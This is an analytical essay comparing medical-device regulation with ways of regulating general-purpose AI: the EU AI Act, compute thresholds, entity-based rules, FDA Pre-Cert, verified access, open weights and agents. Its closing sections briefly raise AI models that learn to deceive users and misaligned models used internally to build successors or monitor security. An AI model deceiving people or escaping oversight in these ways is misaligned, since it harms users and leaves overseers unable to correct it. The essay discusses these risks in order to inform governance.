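A regulator can define a good result for a mammography machine, a heart valve or a laboratory test because each has a known purpose, but a general-purpose assistant has many possible uses. Suppose the hospital buys an assistant built on a foundation model and opens it to all its staff. A doctor uses it to summarize a patient's history, a manager to draft a letter to an insurer, and a programmer to repair the software that carries laboratory results. Meanwhile, a stranger uses the same foundation model to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network.

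The hospital can still test the uses it chooses and train its staff for them. But neither check applies to the stranger, nor does a device review that covers only the summaries.

### Europe's division of duties

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI in most fields and has duties for all three targets, so it shows how the medical division might work elsewhere. The Act calls the developer a "provider" and the deploying institution a "deployer". Its strictest rules for finished products cover "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI used for hiring, credit or ranking emergency patients. These are the main duties in the Act, whose versions EUR-Lex publishes:

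| Target | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | The developer documents the model, adopts a copyright policy and summarizes the training content. For the most advanced models, it also assesses and reduces systemic risks. | Since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
| High-risk system | The developer manages the risks, tests the system and completes a conformity assessment. | December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices |
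| Deploying institution | The institution follows the instructions, monitors the system and keeps its logs. | Same dates as for high-risk systems |
| User | The institution chooses human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. | Same dates as for high-risk systems |

The Act makes the institution responsible for choosing users well and giving them enough authority, but it doesn't require those users to pass an exam or hold a licence. A nurse who isn't allowed to override a faulty alarm would be a poor choice of overseer, even if she were well trained.

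A deploying institution takes on the developer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a lower-risk system a high-risk purpose, for example by setting up its general assistant to rank emergency patients. American laboratories face a similar rule when they modify a test kit. Assigning duties this way works well for systems with no single use, because whoever gives the system a risky use must show that it is safe for that use.

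The answer works less well when no organization chooses what the assistant is used for. A doctor may ask it about a drug dose although the hospital bought it for writing letters. A patient who asks the same question at home isn't a deployer under the EU AI Act, because the definition excludes personal use.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit had been due in August 2026. The National Law Review puts AI in medical devices in the later group, whose duties were postponed by a year, to August 2028. A device already on sale by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

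The amendments also weakened a duty that concerns users of all AI systems, risky or not. Companies previously had to try to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers wanted to spare small companies the burden. A hospital could probably meet the new duty with a course that has no test, which would fall well short of credentialing.

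Another change should help institutions that adapt a system for a high-risk use. The original developer will have to tell them about known limitations and failure modes, and give them technical access for testing where they need it. This resembles the hazard log that developers in England give to hospitals. However, a developer is exempt if it clearly prohibits turning its system into a high-risk one, so sellers of general assistants have a reason to include that prohibition in their terms.

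For now, Europe mainly enforces rules on models and a few rules on particular practices. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the powers over general-purpose models that the European Commission gained on August 2. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrections, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission.

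The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the other rules in force, including bans on certain practices and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that its AI Office enforces these rules for systems from the same company as the underlying model, while national authorities handle most others.

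A European hospital with a sepsis alarm must already follow medical device law, but its duty under the AI Act to assign someone competent to oversee the alarm doesn't begin until August 2028.

### Choosing models by computing power

Regulators want to apply their strictest rules only to dangerous models, and most have chosen to identify these by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank article by Maldonado, compares the current laws. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶.

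Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, made the early case for regulating models above a threshold of training compute. They argued that more compute usually produced a more capable model, that regulators could measure it fairly easily, and that a threshold would exempt small companies because they couldn't afford large training runs. But they warned that new methods might need less compute and that developers might count their compute in ways that kept them under the threshold. They compared this to people splitting up bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

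Both parts of that assessment have held up. The threshold singled out a few models at first, and the first to pass 10²⁶ was Grok 3, in February 2025. But Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 models will have passed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Capable models can also fall below the threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model three years later with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁵. American law would then exclude a model as capable as one it covers.

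Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model use more compute on each answer. Neither adds much to the model's own training compute. Maldonado therefore wants Congress to have a federal agency define advanced models by what they can do and update the definition regularly.

### Regulating uses

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) proposes starting from what people use a model for. It compares a large pickup truck, which careful drivers take through a city at 10 mph, with small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the truck is more powerful. Similarly, a small model that makes decisions about patients may do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory.

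Under the scheme, developers would disclose whether a model's training data suit its intended use, where the data came from, and how old they are. A model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals, for example, may do badly in rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. An industry body or government agency could then rate the model for particular uses, and the rating might expire sooner in some fields than in others.

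The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied between hospitals, which supports this argument. But a rating of the training data wouldn't show differences in workflow, such as how soon a hospital draws blood. It also doesn't address deliberate misuse of the model.

Frazier and Reddie accept that compute could still be a reason to examine a model more closely. Maldonado would have separate laws, regulating models to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties and regulating how they are used to prevent harms such as discrimination. This division seems right because a hospital can check whether an assistant treats some patients unfairly, but it cannot check whether the assistant could help someone make a biological weapon.

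### The developer as an organization

Checks on the model, the deploying institution and the user all leave out the organization that trains the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this organization should be the main target for the most advanced AI. Its illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The paper estimates that only five to ten American companies build such systems.

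Their case against choosing models by compute includes the problems above and the difficulty of deciding what to count. It is unclear, for example, whether to count the compute lost when a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it, or the compute used to produce artificial training data. A hundred small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses the threshold. A rule that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would be worse, because developers could avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

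Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to regulating AI according to how it is used. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably can't detect this, and some of them may be its victims. Lawmakers also can't list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Rules on use can be very broad too. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a business to complete an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

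Regulating the company avoids some of these difficulties. A regulator could require the company to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangers in its systems, and to report major decisions in between. Nobody would have to decide whether an update counts as a new model, which would help because AI systems are updated too often for three-year surveys or fixed certificates to work well.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, while one failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. The sepsis alarm is somewhere in between, since its developer can change every copy with an update.

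Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and there would be few companies to watch. The second, harder objection is that small companies may eventually build dangerous models too. They admit they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules.

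California's law already combines the two approaches. It covers models above the compute threshold, but its strictest duties apply only if the developer also has at least $500 million in revenue. This spares small companies the strictest duties while still regulating large companies' models.

As with hospital accreditation, a check on the organization needs to look at results as well as procedures, because a developer can appoint a risk officer, write an excellent safety plan and still release a dangerous model.

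### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

Medicine has tried something close to this. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert, short for precertification, to see whether it could rely partly on the quality of a software company when it reviewed that company's devices. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* sets out the design:

1. The FDA would appraise the company's culture of quality and how it builds and maintains software.
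2. It would decide whether a particular product needed review before sale.
3. If so, the product would get a shorter review.
4. The company would then monitor how the product performed in use.

Only nine companies took part, because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more parties. The FDA interviewed their staff, studied their records, and gathered about 250 possible measures of performance, such as how many defects a company found and how often it had to withdraw an update. According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency learned more from measures that showed whether a company's methods worked over time than from written procedures alone.

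The pilot ended in September 2022 largely because the FDA lacked the legal powers it needed. The FDA could not require companies to give it extra information. It could formally try the approach only on devices that took the De Novo route, so few were available. Any special rules it set for one of those devices would also have applied to later equivalents from companies outside the pilot. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority for the full plan.

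The pilot therefore ended without a proper test of whether certifying companies makes patients safer. But the FDA did conclude from it that appraising the company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of each product for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for new or higher-risk ones. For example, an appraisal might show that the developer of the sepsis alarm withdraws bad updates within a day, but it would not show whether the alarm detects sepsis in patients over 80.

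The pilot also showed how hard it is to rely on a colleague's appraisal. FDA reviewers who hadn't been closely involved in one found that a short summary left them with more questions than answers. They needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or the full report.

Pre-Cert would have reviewed companies in order to reduce the existing review of their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan would add a review of companies whose models often face no mandatory review before release, at least in the United States. The FDA's finding is therefore a stronger argument against dropping product tests than against inspecting developers.

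### Verified access

Some AI companies now decide for themselves who may use their models' most dangerous abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for cybersecurity work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that it later added higher tiers for people who provide more proof that they defend computer systems. Individuals must pass a government ID check and, since September, must also log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anyone who refuses these checks can still use an ordinary account.

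For biology, OpenAI vets organizations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organization and what it plans to do. GPT-Rosalind, the company's specialized life-sciences model, has stricter conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists three: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper controls against abuse, and access only for approved users in secure settings. The model became available to eligible organizations worldwide in September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that an organization's approval determines which workspaces and products it may use.

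The biology programme resembles hospital privileges because access depends on both the institution and the person. But a hospital requires privileges mainly to prevent accidents, so it checks whether a surgeon is competent. Verified access is mainly meant to prevent deliberate misuse, which competence does not prevent. A skilled security researcher can look for a flaw in a hospital's network in order to fix it or to exploit it, and an exam would not reveal which the researcher intends.

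The checks can establish who someone is, where they work and what they say they will do, but not what they intend or what happens to the answers once they leave the system. An employee of an approved laboratory could still pass the answers to someone else. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application form, that the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse, but says they should greatly reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards.

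Verification still helps, because it deters people who don't want to give their names and makes it easier to find those who misuse their access. But one company's refusal doesn't stop an applicant from trying another. Medicine reduces this problem with a shared register, the National Practitioner Data Bank. AI companies would need to share a similar register, with a way for people to challenge mistakes. Each company also has a financial interest in approving customers, so an outsider should check a sample of its decisions.

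### Strangers, copies and agents

Medical checks mostly protect the patient, who accepts a risk in the hope of a benefit. The FDA can approve a risky heart valve because the patient who might die from it might also die without it. But if someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the victims never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the model. They also don't appear in the user's records, so neither the user's institution nor its registry would count them.

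Medicine does have some harms of this kind. Unnecessary antibiotics help bacteria become resistant, which endangers people the prescribing doctor will never meet. But that harm builds up slowly, over many prescriptions, while a single user of a powerful model might cause a disaster. If a million people use a model and ten of them want to attack a hospital, a regulator will learn almost nothing about those ten from a trial that measures how the model serves the average user. Testers have to find out how much the model could help the most dangerous user.

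Openly released models are also hard to recall. Hospitals can repair or return an infusion pump that its maker recalls, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can download a copy and keep it. The closest medical example is probably a faulty hip implant, which surgeons can't easily remove, though an implant can't be copied the way weights can.

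*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they built and tested each model and what risks they know of. Businesses could buy only registered models, so the government could quickly stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. Suspension would work well on a hospital, which wants to obey the law, but would do little to stop a criminal who has a copy on a private computer.

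The FDA's idea of accepting less proof before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards therefore works poorly for open models. Monitoring might reveal a danger, but the developer could no longer remove it. Before releasing the weights, the developer should also test what the model can do without its safeguards, because some users will try to remove them.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, weaken the check on the user. A doctor can examine a patient before acting on a sepsis score, but an agent working overnight may take 1,000 steps before anyone looks at what it has done. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A person who approves the final result may not notice an error at step 40, and some steps, such as deleting a record, may be impossible to undo.

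Implanted defibrillators also act without a user, and patients are safer for it. But a defibrillator makes only one decision, and engineers can test it on recordings of the heart rhythms it will face, whereas a general agent could be given almost any task next. Hadfield points out that agents are not yet subjects of legal systems, and proposes registering and identifying them too. Until governments do that, the organization that starts an agent is the best one to hold responsible. A hospital, for example, chooses which accounts its agent can open and which steps need a person's approval, much as it decides which operations a surgeon may perform.

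### Dangers inside the developer

The medical checks start too late for some of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. A foreign government could steal a developer's methods, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. The developer might also use a model with harmful aims to build the next model or monitor the company's security, so the problem could spread before any customer had used either model.

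Defenders of the medical comparison can reply that medicine also checks products before use. In the United States, a company that wants to try a high-risk device on patients generally needs permission from the FDA and an ethics committee first. The FDA also inspects factories before granting premarket approval, so it checks the organization as well as the product. Europe's requirement that developers notify the Commission during development applies the same principle to AI.

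That reply is right about the timing, but medicine's early checks mostly protect the people who take part in a trial or later receive the device. An untested valve harms nobody while it is in storage, whereas an untested model may already be running on the developer's computers, with access to the developer's code and network. For AI, the check would have to begin when the developer first uses the model internally, which could be months before a sale.

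Outsiders also have less chance to find problems themselves. As Hadfield notes, researchers can buy a medical device, take it apart and test it, whereas the most advanced models remain largely hidden inside the companies that build them. The Commission's power to obtain access to a model partly solves this in Europe. But studying the model won't reveal whether an employee could leave the company with a copy of it. To find out, an inspector would have to visit the company and, with its permission, try to take a copy out.
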